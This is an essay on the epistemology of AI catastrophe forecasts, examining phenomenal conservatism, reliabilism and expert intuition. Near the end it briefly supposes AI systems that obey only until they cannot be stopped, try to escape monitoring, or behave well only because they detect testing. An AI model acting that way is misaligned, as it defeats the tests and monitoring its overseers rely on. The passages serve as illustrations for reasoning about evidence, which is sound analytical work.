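A forecaster with a p(doom) of 10% watches an AI system do something that alarms her, and the impression leads her to double her odds. She keeps thinking back to it, and each time it feels just as alarming, so she doubles them again.

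| Times she has counted the impression | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| 2 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| 3 | 8 to 9 | 47% |
| 4 | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| 5 | 32 to 9 | 78% |

After ten rounds she would be above 99%, though she has learned nothing since the first. Ordinary conditioning prevents this, because once a statement has probability 1, conditioning on it again changes nothing. If she can't put her impression into words, she has no such statement to check whether she has already counted it.

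The usual reply is that Field was wrong to tie the factor to the sensation. The mathematician Carl Wagner argued in 2002 that equal factors should represent equal amounts of learning, and you can learn a lot from a sensation the first time and almost nothing from the same sensation the second time. Suppose that after the cloth has looked green once, it will look green at the next glance 95% of the time if it is green and 90% of the time if it isn't. The second glance then has a factor of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If the first glance doubles the odds and each of the next four multiplies them by that smaller factor, a probability of 10% rises to about 22%, instead of the 78% that five doublings would give.

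The mathematics still holds under this reply, but the forecaster has to judge how much of each impression is new, which is hard when she can't describe her impressions. Unease after each of five product launches, for example, could be five separate pieces of evidence or a single mood that lasted a year.

She can check whether she is responding to evidence without describing that evidence. Before she looks at new evidence, her probability should equal the average of the probabilities she might have afterwards, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If her probability is 10% and she thinks there is an even chance that looking will raise it to 15%, it should average 5% in the remaining cases. If she can predict that an evening of brooding on the same incident will raise her figure, the rise isn't a response to evidence. The five doublings fail this test at every step after the first.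 Thinking harder about an old experience can still teach her something, for instance that it had an innocent explanation, but then she should expect her figure to fall on some evenings.

### Does total evidence include what can't be stated?

Jeffrey studied with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in Chicago, and in *Richard Jeffrey, Curriculum Vitae* he traces his view of probability to that training. In 1950 Carnap had laid down a Requirement of Total Evidence, which holds that a person should bet on the probability given all the relevant evidence available to them at the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he regarded the requirement as part of the method for applying inductive logic. Deductive logic doesn't need it, because a valid proof stays valid whatever else you learn. But new evidence can change a probability. The voice on the recording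 makes it 90% likely that the speaker is Gielgud, but a label that reads "Olivier" could reverse that.

Carnap's requirement of total evidence covers only evidence that can be written down, so a forecaster who follows it strictly doesn't have to count an impression she can't state. In *Probabilistic inference and the concept of total evidence*, Suppes objected to the requirement partly because it assumes an explicit list of evidence. He pointed out that people estimating parameters in practice often leave out some of their experimental data because using all of it would be too unwieldy.

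Jeffrey called the requirement "defunct" but kept a condition he called its ghost: you may condition on a statement only if learning it doesn't change your probabilities *given* that statement. Suppose the engineer reads a report on her system, and her weeks with it have also left her alarmed. If the alarm has changed what she would expect given the report, she can't get her new probabilities by conditioning on the report alone. She has to either account for the alarm or decide that it shouldn't have changed her expectations.

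There is also a practical argument for counting evidence you can't put into words. In *The requirement of total evidence*, Schurz justifies the requirement with a proof by the statistician I. J. Good that looking at free evidence before making a decision never lowers the decision's expected value, because you can always ignore the evidence and choose as you would have anyway. The basic idea doesn't depend on being able to describe what you saw. If you had to name the reader on the recording, you would expect to be right 90% of the time by trusting your ear and half the time by ignoring it.

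So a forecaster should count her unstated impressions, but Good's argument assumes that she will give them the right weight. Someone who counts one impression five times could easily do worse than someone who ignores it. The right weight may be zero, and Good's argument does not settle whether a strong intuition deserves more.

She must also count the impressions that point the other way. Suppose the alarming incident doubles her odds, and they are halved by another impression she can't put into words, that alarming stories about technology tend to prove unfounded. Together they leave her probability at 10%. If she counts only the first, she reports 18%, and nobody can spot the omission by reading her argument, because neither impression is in it.

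Institutions sometimes have good reasons to leave out relevant evidence. Schurz discusses an apparent conflict between the requirement to use all relevant evidence and rules against discrimination, which can forbid the use of information about an applicant's sex. A government agency could likewise refuse to consider impressions that nobody can check. The engineer would still be right to consider her own impressions when deciding whether to keep working on the system.

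## Whether a strong intuition is itself evidence

Some philosophers hold that a forecaster's impression deserves some weight simply because it strikes her as true, even if she can't put it into words. In *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism* (2007), Michael Huemer defends phenomenal conservatism, the principle that if it seems to a person that *p*, then, as long as there are no defeaters, the person thereby has at least some justification for believing *p*. On this view, the seeming is enough by itself, so the person doesn't have to explain it or show that such seemings are usually right.

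Huemer counts intuitions as seemings, along with sights and memories. A seeming isn't a belief, since a stick half under water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. Not every inclination to believe something is a seeming. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism*, Huemer contrasts believing something because it seems true with believing it to fit in with others who do. So phenomenal conservatism gives no support to someone who is drawn to a high p(doom) mainly because their friends have one.

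He also distinguishes two kinds of defeater. If the stick feels straight, you have evidence that it isn't bent, which is a rebutting defeater. If an object looks red and you learn that a red lamp is shining on it, you have an undercutting defeater. The object may still be red, but you can no longer rely on how it looks to tell.

### Does rejecting the principle defeat itself?

Huemer's most controversial argument is that nobody can justifiably reject phenomenal conservatism:

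1. People base their beliefs on how things seem to them, apart from exceptions such as self-deception and leaps of faith.
2. A belief is justified only if its basis is a source of justification.
3. So if seemings are not a source of justification, no belief is justified.
4. That includes the belief that phenomenal conservatism is false.

Huemer supports the first premise by pointing out that someone who seems to see a cat on the couch will believe there is a cat whether or not one is there. The cat affects the belief only by affecting how things look. For the second premise, he imagines Henry, who knows good arguments for evolution but stubbornly rejects it until his tarot reader tells him it is true. Henry had good reasons to believe in evolution, but his belief isn't justified, because he doesn't hold it for those reasons. Huemer gets from the four steps to phenomenal conservatism itself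 by adding only that some beliefs are justified.

The most damaging objection is that the argument proves too little. *Huemer's Self-Defeat Argument*, a 2010 essay, presents a version that concludes only that appearances *sometimes* justify beliefs. Someone could accept that and trust sight, memory and logical intuition while giving no weight to hunches about future technology. Huemer replies that whatever makes some appearances justify beliefs must also be part of why people hold those beliefs. For example, the philosopher Laurence BonJour trusts intuitions in which something seems necessarily true. Huemer objects that people believe that 1 + 2 = 3 because it seems true, and would believe it even if they had no concept of necessity.

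The philosopher Peter Markie answers that justification may depend on background conditions that play no part in causing the belief. A match lights because someone strikes it, but only if there is oxygen in the room. Similarly, an intuition might justify a belief only if it came from suitable training, even though the person holds the belief simply because it seems true. If so, someone can deny that untrained intuitions about AI are evidence without undermining her own position.

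Others object to the first premise because you can accept the result of a long calculation without the result seeming true. Huemer can reply that the steps seemed true. This protects the argument but makes the principle less useful to anyone whose p(doom) comes from a chain of reasoning, because critics can then examine the steps. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi argues that defenders of rival theories can construct self-defeat arguments of their own. Even Chris Tucker, who accepts phenomenal conservatism, distances himself from the self-defeat argument in his introduction to *Seemings and Justification*.

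In *Phenomenal Conservatism and Cognitive Penetration* (2013), Matthew McGrath considers a simpler argument for the principle. If it seems to someone that *p*, and she has no evidence against *p* or against the seeming, it would be odd for her to disbelieve *p* or stay neutral, so belief looks like the only reasonable attitude. Tucker points out that this may show only that the other attitudes would clash with how things seem to her. A man whose ultimate aim is to eat every rock he finds would be inconsistent if he left one on the ground, but that doesn't make eating it sensible. Likewise, a forecaster might be incoherent if she ignored her sense that a plan will fail, and still not be justified in trusting that sense.

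### Jill and the gold prospector

The best-known counterexamples involve seemings with bad causes. Siegel, in *An epistemic puzzle*, describes Jill, who fears for no good reason that Jack is angry with her. When she sees him, her fear makes his neutral face look angry. She doesn't know this, so she trusts what she sees. She has no defeater, so if Huemer is right, she now has some justification for thinking that Jack is angry. But it is hard to see how an unreasonable fear could become reasonable by shaping the experience that seems to confirm it.

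*Cognitive Penetrability and Perceptual Justification* (2011) gives an earlier version of the case, in which an unjustified belief has the same effect as the fear. Siegel compares this to a gossip circle in which Jill tells Jack a rumor, and Jack forgets where he heard it and repeats it to her. Jill would be silly to treat his report as much additional support. Siegel also discusses early microscope users who thought that sperm cells contained tiny embryos. Some of them claimed to see the embryos. This example is closer to AI forecasting because the observers were investigating an unsettled question and already favored a theory about it.

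Markie's counterexample to phenomenal conservatism involves two people panning for gold. One has learned to recognize gold nuggets by sight. The other hasn't, but badly wants to find one. They find a pebble that looks like gold to both of them, to the first because of his training and to the second because of his wish. The pebble is gold, so both are right. According to phenomenal conservatism, both beliefs are justified, but Markie thinks wishful thinking obviously shouldn't give the second prospector's belief the same standing as the first's.

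Huemer accepts that Jill and the wishful prospector could be justified. But he thinks real people in their position would usually have defeaters, since an untrained prospector generally knows he can't tell gold from other yellow stones. He compares those without a defeater to someone who unknowingly caused his own hallucination. It seems reasonable for that person to believe what he sees.

Tucker admits that he sometimes shares the feeling that the wishful prospector has no justification, but suggests that it may be a response to some other fault. The prospector may lack whatever turns a true belief into knowledge, or he may be to blame for letting a wish affect what he sees. In *If Dogmatists Have a Problem with Cognitive Penetration, You Do Too*, Tucker adds that rival theories do no better. Reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to yield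 true beliefs, would have to count wishful thinking as justified in a world where a spirit made people's wishes come true. Tucker concedes that little of this shows the original objection is mistaken.

McGrath's diagnosis is more convincing, because he finds the fault in the step from one seeming to another. At first the pebble only looks yellowish to the untrained prospector. Then, because he wants to find gold, it looks like gold to him. If he had moved between two beliefs this way, we would say he had jumped to a conclusion. McGrath thinks a jump between seemings is no better, and that the second seeming can't justify anything the first didn't support.

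His account can be applied to an alignment researcher reading a proposal to keep an AI system safe. She notices that it relies on people spotting the system's lies, and it immediately seems to her that the plan will fail. She is like the trained prospector if this impression comes from having seen many similar proposals go wrong, and like the other prospector if it comes from dread. The two cases might feel the same to her, but she can write down the weakness she noticed and ask how strongly it would support her conclusion if a colleague had told her about it.

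### Facts as evidence

Some philosophers deny that intuitions are the evidence at all. Timothy Williamson holds that a person's evidence is what the person knows. Suppose a man reads the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right. His belief is true and reasonable, but most philosophers would say he doesn't know the time. In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), Williamson argues that in cases like this the evidence against defining knowledge as justified true belief is the fact that the man doesn't know the time, not philosophers' intuition that he doesn't. He thinks philosophers cite their intuitions instead because they want a starting point their opponents will accept.

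Herman Cappelen, in *Philosophy Without Intuitions* (2012), examined well-known thought experiments and argued that the philosophers who devised them generally give reasons for their verdicts and don't rest their case on intuitions. When philosophers write "intuitively", they are often only hedging or indicating that they haven't yet examined the matter closely. Hinton seems to use "gut" in much the same way when he says that his 10 to 20% is a guess.

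Williamson's view still allows for tacit grounds. If the researcher knows that the plan has a fatal flaw, that fact is part of her evidence even if she can't explain how she recognized it. If she is wrong about the flaw, she has no such evidence, however obvious the flaw seems. She might still know that she feels alarmed, and this could be evidence too, provided such feelings tend to accompany plans that fail.

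Huemer would answer that facts enter anyone's reasoning only through appearances. *Evidence Is Seemings* traces the DNA evidence in a criminal case back to an investigator who seemed to see a hair. The two views differ when a strong intuition is false. Philosophers once found it obvious that every condition defines a set. That principle implies that there is a set of all sets that aren't members of themselves, which would be a member of itself if and only if it wasn't. On Williamson's view, the principle was never part of anyone's evidence, because nobody can know a falsehood. Huemer thinks people had some justification for it until they learned of the contradiction. He notes that the principle still seems right to people who know it is wrong, so an intuition can remain just as strong after it has lost its value as evidence.

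### Can it seem 40% likely that everyone dies?

"This plan will fail" can seem true, since it is about a particular plan and will turn out either true or false. "It is 40% likely that everyone dies" is harder to fit into phenomenal conservatism. McGrath says that seemings, as phenomenal conservatives use the word, feel as if they reveal how things are, and not merely what is somewhat likely. If so, no seeming has a probability of 40% as its content. Huemer allows that a conclusion can seem likely given certain premises, but "likely" is much less precise than "40%".

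Philosophers discuss a similar problem about a speckled hen. When you clearly see a hen with 48 speckles, it may seem to you only that the hen has many speckles, not that it has exactly 48. Tucker and others distinguish the picture in a person's mind from how things seem to that person, and the picture can contain details that are missing from how things seem. A forecaster's total impression of AI might be just as rich without making any exact probability seem right.

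She could narrow it down with comparisons. Suppose it seems to her that an AI catastrophe is more likely than rolling a six on a die (about 17%) and less likely than a coin landing heads (50%). If she has no clear impression about anything in between, her intuition supports a range from 17% to 50%. If she publishes 40%, she chose that point in the range for some other reason or for no reason.

It also matters what the 40% is about. If she is only reporting how confident she feels, phenomenal conservatism gives her some justification for believing that she is 40% confident, but that doesn't make 40% a reasonable level of confidence. For the principle to support the estimate, it has to seem to her that her *evidence* makes catastrophe 40% likely. People may be able to have seemings like this. A weather forecaster who has compared thousands of predictions with the next day's weather might look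 at the sky and have it seem to her that there is a 40% chance of rain. But the weather forecaster learned this from how often it rained, and forecasters of AI catastrophe get no such feedback.

The researcher's intuition that a plan will fail needs no number, but it supports only one part of her p(doom).

### When equally informed people have the opposite intuition

Hinton and LeCun have both worked on neural networks for decades, but Hinton finds the danger serious and LeCun finds it remote. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, has noted that researchers' models of the problem contradict one another. Knowing about such disagreement can give someone both a rebutting and an undercutting defeater for her own intuition. The other person's intuition is some evidence that hers is false, and the disagreement is evidence that people with their kind of background aren't reliable on the question.

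Suppose ten equally informed researchers consider a plan, and each starts by giving it a 50% chance of failing. An intuition that it will fail triples the odds of failure, and an intuition that it will work divides them by three. If one researcher has the intuition that it will fail and considers only that, her probability of failure rises to 75%. If she then learns that the ten are evenly split, and has no reason to think her intuition is better than the others', the intuitions cancel out and she should return to 50%.

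If the researchers split six to four, four of the alarmed researchers would cancel out the four who aren't alarmed, and the remaining two would multiply the odds by nine, raising the probability to 90%. But as with the pathologist and the doctor, the multiplication works only if the researchers' evidence doesn't overlap. If the six alarmed researchers all got their sense of the problem from the same few essays, their intuitions together may be little stronger as evidence than one researcher's.

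The researcher may have a reason to trust herself more than she trusts the others, such as a better record with similar plans. She may also feel that they are missing something. Peter van Inwagen has suggested that he may have a philosophical insight he can't communicate to people as able as he is, but they can suppose the same about themselves. Phenomenal conservatism seems too lenient in such disagreements. *Huemer's Self-Defeat Argument* points out that, for Huemer, defeaters must themselves rest on appearances. If all her critics seem confused to the researcher, she may therefore have little to defeat her intuition, and they may be in the same position if she seems confused to them. Each could be justified from their own point of view, but a listener who knows about both sides has no reason to favor either.

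### How strong a starting point

If phenomenal conservatism is true, a researcher to whom it seems that a plan will fail has some initial justification for believing it will, without first having to explain the intuition or prove it reliable. But Moretti argues in *Phenomenal conservatism and the problem of reflective awareness* that people can lose this justification just by reflecting on their seemings and speculating about what caused them. Anyone who asks whether her pessimism comes from experience or from her social circle is doing this, and most people who publish a p(doom) have faced that question.

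The principle also leaves open how much justification she starts with. Lasonen Aarnio distinguishes a minimal version, in which a seeming gives some justification, from a standard one, in which it gives enough to justify belief. Huemer's 2007 wording is the minimal version. He added "at least some degree of" so that a weak and wavering appearance wouldn't have to justify a belief fully.

If the boost is small, the counterexamples are less troubling, because Jill gets only a little support from Jack's face. But Siegel objects that seeing a jar of mustard in the fridge would then also give only a small boost. Huemer could reply that the belief about the mustard has a great deal of other support, because you can pick up the jar, read the label and taste what is inside. An intuition about an untried plan has much less other support.

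The weight of an intuition that a plan is doomed depends on how much more often the researcher has it about plans that would fail than about plans that would work. How strong the intuition feels is a poor guide to that weight. In the table below, she starts with a 50% probability that a given plan will fail, and 90% of the plans that would fail strike her as doomed.

| Share of workable plans that also strike her as doomed | Bayes factor | Probability of failure after the intuition |
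|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.5 | 82% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 90% | 1 | 50% |

The intuition could feel equally strong in all three rows. In the last row, it is worthless as evidence because she finds nearly every plan hopeless. Under phenomenal conservatism, she would still have some justification for trusting it until she had reason to suspect that she judges plans this way. She can look for such a reason by asking whether she has ever expected a plan to work.

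Huemer himself holds that acting on a belief may take more justification when the consequences are serious. His example is a fanatic to whom it simply seems that he should kill everyone who rejects his religion. This principle limits what an alarmed researcher may do on intuition alone, though she needs much less justification to spend a month looking for the flaw she senses. It also applies to an executive to whom it seems that a new AI system is safe. He too starts with some justification, but he would need a great deal more before releasing the system.

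## Whether a forecaster must be able to state reasons to be justified

Phenomenal conservatives judge whether a forecast is justified by how things seem to the forecaster, while reliabilists look at how often judgments like hers turn out right, whether or not she knows how she makes them. If reliabilists are correct, a researcher could be justified in a high p(doom) without being able to give any reason for it.

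People who demand reasons often fail to distinguish between having a reason, being able to find it by reflection, and being able to put it into words. Suppose a man can tell over the phone that his sister is tired. His reason is the sound of her voice. If he thinks about it, he can recognize that he is judging by her voice, but he may be unable to say how it sounds different.

Internalism is the view that what justifies a belief must be accessible to the person's own reflection. It requires a forecaster to be able to notice her grounds, not to describe them. The Information Philosopher's *Laurence BonJour* quotes BonJour, a well-known internalist philosopher, as saying that having a reason is "an essentially internalist notion", but having a reason in his sense isn't the same as being able to state it. So a critic who says that a forecaster can't be justified unless she can explain her probability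 is asking for more than an internalist has to.

### Goldman's reliabilism

In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Goldman also dropped the requirement of access. He didn't assume that people with a justified belief can state a justification for it, or even know that it is justified. He thought animals and young children surely have justified beliefs, although they have no views about where their beliefs come from.

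People regard perception, memory and careful reasoning as good ways of forming beliefs, and wishful thinking and hasty generalization as bad ones. Goldman noted that the good ways mostly produce true beliefs, while the bad ones often produce false beliefs. He concluded that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that caused it. Reasoning needs a separate rule, because even perfect reasoning from false premises can lead to a false conclusion. Goldman therefore asks whether the reasoning usually leads to truth when its premises are true, and whether the premises are justified.

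Goldman's theory, reliabilism, explains how someone can be justified in a belief without being able to state reasons for it. Suppose a researcher worked through a long argument about AI years ago, accepted its conclusion and has since forgotten the steps. Goldman thinks that if the original evidence was compelling, memory can preserve her justification, even though she would be "at a loss" if anyone asked for it. But the theory doesn't justify gut feelings in general. Goldman lists "mere hunch or guesswork" among the bad processes for forming beliefs, so if Hinton is right that his 10 to 20% is a guess, it isn't justified under reliabilism.

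Goldman wrote about beliefs, which are true or false. A probability of 20% is neither, so reliabilists need another measure of success. In *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, Beddor (2026) proposes that a probability someone starts with, before having any evidence, is justified only if it is accurate enough on average across situations relevantly similar to that person's own. One way to score accuracy is to square the difference between the probability and the truth (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't) and subtract the result from 1.

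The same sum works for a p(doom). Suppose AI kills everyone in 20% of the situations relevantly similar to ours.

| p(doom) | Score where AI kills everyone | Score where it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 95% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

The best probability always equals the share of similar situations in which the event happens, here 20%. Nobody can discover that share by reflection, so a forecaster could have the best figure without any sign that she does. The scores for 1% and 20% are also close, and whether both are good enough depends on the minimum score required. Beddor suggests setting that minimum at the highest score the person can reach on the topic. Someone facing a question that nobody can answer well might then be justified with a poor score, and a listener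 would learn little from hearing that her figure was justified.

Other reliabilists, such as Dunn (2014) in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, prefer to measure calibration. One reason, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), is that a process that rightly produces middling probabilities can never score very highly for accuracy. If you see the vague outline of what may be a horse, 60% might be the right probability, but it will never be close to the truth. Goldman worried that a person who is right 70% of the time could be well calibrated just by giving 70% to everything she believes. Dunn answers that the process must also stay calibrated in nearby situations, where she might be right more or less often.

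### Norman and Mr. Truetemp

In his 1980 objection to reliabilism, BonJour imagines a man called Norman who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance. Norman has no evidence for or against the existence of such powers or his having one. One day his power makes him believe that the President is in New York, though he has no vision of the city. Reliabilism seems to imply that the belief is justified, but BonJour thinks it plainly isn't.

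Lehrer (1990), in *Theory of Knowledge*, used a similar case. A surgeon secretly implants a device in Mr. Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and makes him think, correctly, that it is 104 degrees. Truetemp has no idea why he has such thoughts and never checks a thermometer. Lehrer concludes that Truetemp doesn't *know* the temperature, however accurate he is.

A forecaster who can't explain her p(doom) resembles Norman in having a conviction and no account of where it came from, but if it comes from years of reading safety proposals and watching AI systems, she has plenty of evidence, even if she can't say which parts of it influenced her. Several replies to BonJour depend on this difference. Juan Comesaña adds to reliabilism the condition that a belief must be based on some evidence, which Norman doesn't have. Jack Lyons holds that a belief reached without inference is justified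 only if it comes from a system that the person developed through learning and inborn constraints. A pathologist's trained eye meets this condition, but Truetemp's implant doesn't, and neither does Norman's power if he got it from, say, a recent encounter with radioactive waste.

Goldman later suggested that people judge Norman's belief by comparing how he formed it with mental lists of good and bad ways of forming beliefs. Clairvoyance resembles things on the bad list, so they call his belief unjustified even after hearing that his power is reliable. Listeners may judge AI forecasters in the same way. Regardless of how reliable a pessimist is, they may be inclined to trust her if they think of her as an experienced engineer, but not if they think of her as a doomsday prophet.

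Goldman had seen in 1979 that a reliable process isn't enough to justify a belief. In his example, Jones has accurate memories of being seven, but his parents, whom he has every reason to trust, tell him falsely that he had amnesia at that age and later developed false memories of it. Jones goes on believing his memories. His beliefs come from a reliable process, but Goldman agrees that they aren't justified, because Jones ignores strong evidence against them. Goldman therefore added a no-defeater clause, which requires that the person have no other reliable process available that would have led them to give up the belief if they had used it.

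With this clause, a reliabilist can say that Norman starts out justified but has a defeater. BonJour stipulated that Norman has no evidence about clairvoyance, so the defeater would have to be more ordinary. For example, Norman presumably knows that people don't usually learn where the President is from a thought that pops into their heads. Critics argue that Goldman's wording of the clause has trouble with cases where other evidence defeats the defeater. If Jones learned that his parents had lied, for instance, he would be justified again.

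Some philosophers think BonJour's cases prove little. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, argues that they rely on a questionable idea of what makes someone rational and responsible. This objection may be right about Norman, who has done nothing wrong that he could have noticed. It helps a forecaster less, because she knows that others have asked where her probability comes from.

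### The generality problem

To judge whether a forecaster's process is reliable, we first have to specify the process. A single episode of thinking happens only once, so a success rate has to be measured over a kind of process, and every episode belongs to many kinds. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, give the example of Smith, who looks out of her window and believes there is a maple tree outside. We can correctly describe her as using her eyes, classifying a tree by its leaf shape, or identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window pane). People are fairly reliable when they use their eyes but very unreliable at identifying trees behind solid obstructions. We therefore can't use reliabilism to decide whether Smith's belief is justified until we specify which description counts.

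Suppose an alignment researcher reads a company's safety plan and judges that AI will probably kill everyone. Her supporters can call this expert pattern recognition, which works very well for chess masters. Her critics can call it long-range forecasting of an unprecedented event, and people are bad at forecasting even events that have precedents decades ahead. Both descriptions are true, but she may well be justified if we judge her reliability by the first and almost certainly isn't if we judge it by the second.

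Conee and Feldman say that a solution must give a general rule for choosing the kind of process and produce sensible verdicts, without relying on a separate judgment about the quality of the evidence. They argue that no proposal manages this. Everyday categories are too broad, since the same quick glance can make you sure that there is a tree in the yard but not how many leaves it has. Very narrow categories can count bad reasoning as reliable. Suppose Jones recognizes an elm by counting the notches on a leaf and dividing by six to get the tree's "magic number". If only elms have leaves with that many notches, the narrow process that starts from exactly this sight and ends in "elm" is perfectly reliable, although his reasoning is nonsense. The narrowest description of the process behind a p(doom) is worse still, because that process occurs only once and its entire record depends on how that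 one case turns out.

Some reliabilists answer that psychological research can identify the relevant process by finding out which features of the situation affect how the mind handles the information. Others point to experiments in which people watched clips of characters reaching conclusions and largely agreed on how to describe what the characters had done. Goldman's recent answer is that nobody needs an exact description of the process. If Henry watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots, he can conclude that she is using some reliable technique, even if he can't specify it.

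Goldman's answer shows why the problem is worse for AI forecasts than for beliefs about maple trees. Henry has seen Geraldine's shots go in. We are also sure that Smith is justified, so we can reject any description that implies she isn't. Nobody has seen how forecasts of AI catastrophe turn out, and whether the researcher is justified is in dispute, so each side can choose the description that supports its view.

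### What expert intuition needs

Psychologists have found a better way to sort intuitive judgments than by what people call them. Gary Klein had long studied experts whose intuition worked, such as fire crew commanders, while Daniel Kahneman had long studied how intuition fails. They worked together for several years, expecting to disagree, but reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they mostly agreed.

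Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein adopt Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is nothing more than recognition. A cue in the situation brings back something the expert has stored in memory. Skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough for the cues to be good guides to what will happen. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

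Some nurses in intensive care units for newborns could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and drew out a range of signs. Some weren't yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers confirmed the findings at another hospital and turned them into a training program. The nurses' judgments were good before anyone put the signs into words, which supports Goldman's claim that people can be reliable without being able to explain themselves.

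Kahneman and Klein also cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau of which professions develop real expertise.

| Performance in Shanteau's review | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Good | livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
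| Good at some tasks, poor at others | nurses, physicians, auditors |

The poor performers include highly educated people with decades of experience. Many of them predict what particular people or markets will do and learn the results late or not at all. Practice can't make up for a lack of usable cues in the environment. If public information reliably showed which stock would rise, the price would already reflect it. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasts in the same category as stock picking, citing Tetlock's finding that experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

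People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. An early 20th-century physician often had a hunch that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease, which made his record of predictions look excellent.

None of these people could have told by introspection whether they had real skill. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt he could predict how each would do, and he still felt this after statistics from the training school showed his assessments were almost worthless. He and Klein conclude that there is "no subjective marker" of a correct intuition. People are often confident because their information is consistent, even when it is weak and redundant. A detailed, consistent story about how AI will kill everyone, or a consistent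 one about why everything will be fine, can therefore feel far better supported than it is.

Their conditions ease the generality problem a little. People can ask what the researcher practiced on and what feedback she got, instead of arguing over whether to call her judgment pattern recognition or forecasting.

### Applying the conditions to AI catastrophe

It isn't clear whether AI development is regular enough to provide good cues. If every AI system above some level of ability tries to seize power, there may be early signs that reliably predict catastrophe, and the environment would be regular even though nobody has learned to recognize them. But a catastrophe also depends on how companies and governments behave over years or decades, and predicting that looks much more like the political forecasting at which experts failed. Pessimists and optimists disagree, among other things, about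 whether the technical regularities would outweigh the political accidents.

It is easier to assess whether forecasters have had practice and feedback, because there are no past cases to learn from. Kahneman and Klein hold that without an opportunity to learn, a correct intuition must be due to "a lucky accident or to magic". By their standard, nobody has a skilled intuition about the chance of catastrophe, whether they put it at 1% or 30%. Their conditions don't apply to conclusions that people reach by argument.

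Replacing intuition with a formula wouldn't solve the problem. Simple formulas often beat experts when the cues are weak, mainly because they apply the cues consistently. But building one requires a measurable outcome and similar past cases, and AI catastrophe provides neither.

A defender of tacit grounds can reply that skill carries over from nearby problems, but Kahneman and Klein found that it carries over less than experts tend to think. Auditors who are good at checking what customers owe a company may be much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters do better with temperature than with hail. Experienced firefighters can be unprepared for a skyscraper fire in which the heat shielding has damage they had no reason to expect. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven pattern fractionated expertise and think it is the rule, so skill at designing neural networks is little evidence of skill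 at predicting what they will do to the world.

Klein is more hopeful about experts in unfamiliar situations. Good physicians can sense that a case doesn't fit any known pattern, which prompts them to search deliberately for a diagnosis. An AI researcher might likewise be right to feel that a system is behaving strangely. That feeling is a reason to investigate it, but doesn't yet give the researcher a probability that everyone will die.

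Another reply is that a good theory compresses many past cases, so a forecaster who has absorbed it doesn't need to have seen this one. Engineers could work out how to get a spacecraft to the Moon before anyone had been there, because people had tested the laws of motion on many other objects. This is the most promising reply, but it changes what the forecaster is claiming. The engineers could write down the laws and the calculation. If an alignment theorist can do the same, her forecast rests on an argument, and other people can ask whether the theory is true and whether it covers AI. If she can't, and has only a feel for how the theory applies, then that feel needs training. On Goldman's rule for reasoning, even if she uses the theory flawlessly, her conclusion is justified only if she was justified in accepting the theory.

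A forecaster can also argue that short-range predictions supply the missing feedback. She can predict what next year's systems will be able to do, or how a new model will behave in a test, and find out within months whether she was right. This can improve her judgment of how fast AI is advancing. But Kahneman and Klein warn that professionals such as financial analysts and psychotherapists get ample feedback on their short-term judgments and feel just as confident about their long-term ones, where feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous.

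The short-range results help only to the extent that pessimists and optimists expected different ones. Suppose one theory holds that AI systems will stay obedient as they improve, and another that they will obey only until nobody can stop them. If both give a 90% chance that next year's system will obey, and it does, the Bayes factor is 1. A forecaster could get a hundred such predictions right without learning which theory is true. But suppose the second theory gives a 60% chance that some weaker system will try to escape monitoring within a year, and the first gives only 20%. If one does try, the odds on the second theory triple, and someone who gave it 10% should now give it 25%.

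The feedback might also mislead in the way the physician's did. If a capable system behaves well because it can tell that people are testing it, every test it passes will make its developers more confident for the wrong reason. Their intuition would get better at predicting test results but no better, or even worse, at predicting what the system does after testing.

### Justified without being able to show it

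Two researchers might study the same proposals and both put p(doom) at 30%, feeling equally sure but unable to fully explain why. The first responds to features that correlate with catastrophe in situations like ours, so her estimates would be accurate across those situations, while the second responds to features that merely sound alarming. A reliabilist will say the first researcher may be justified and the second isn't. An internalist who thinks justification depends only on what the researchers can access by reflection will have to treat them alike if their experiences are alike.

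On the reliabilist's view, the first researcher has something valuable, but she can't show it to anyone. She has no record to point to, and her confidence doesn't set her apart from the other researcher, who is just as confident. Nor can she confirm privately that her sense of danger is reliable. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel describes a driver, Roxanne, who trusts her gas gauge. She reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right. After doing this many times, she decides that the gauge is reliable. She could never have caught an error, because she never checked the tank any other way. The researcher would be doing the same if she tested her sense of danger on imagined futures and used that same sense to decide which ones end badly.

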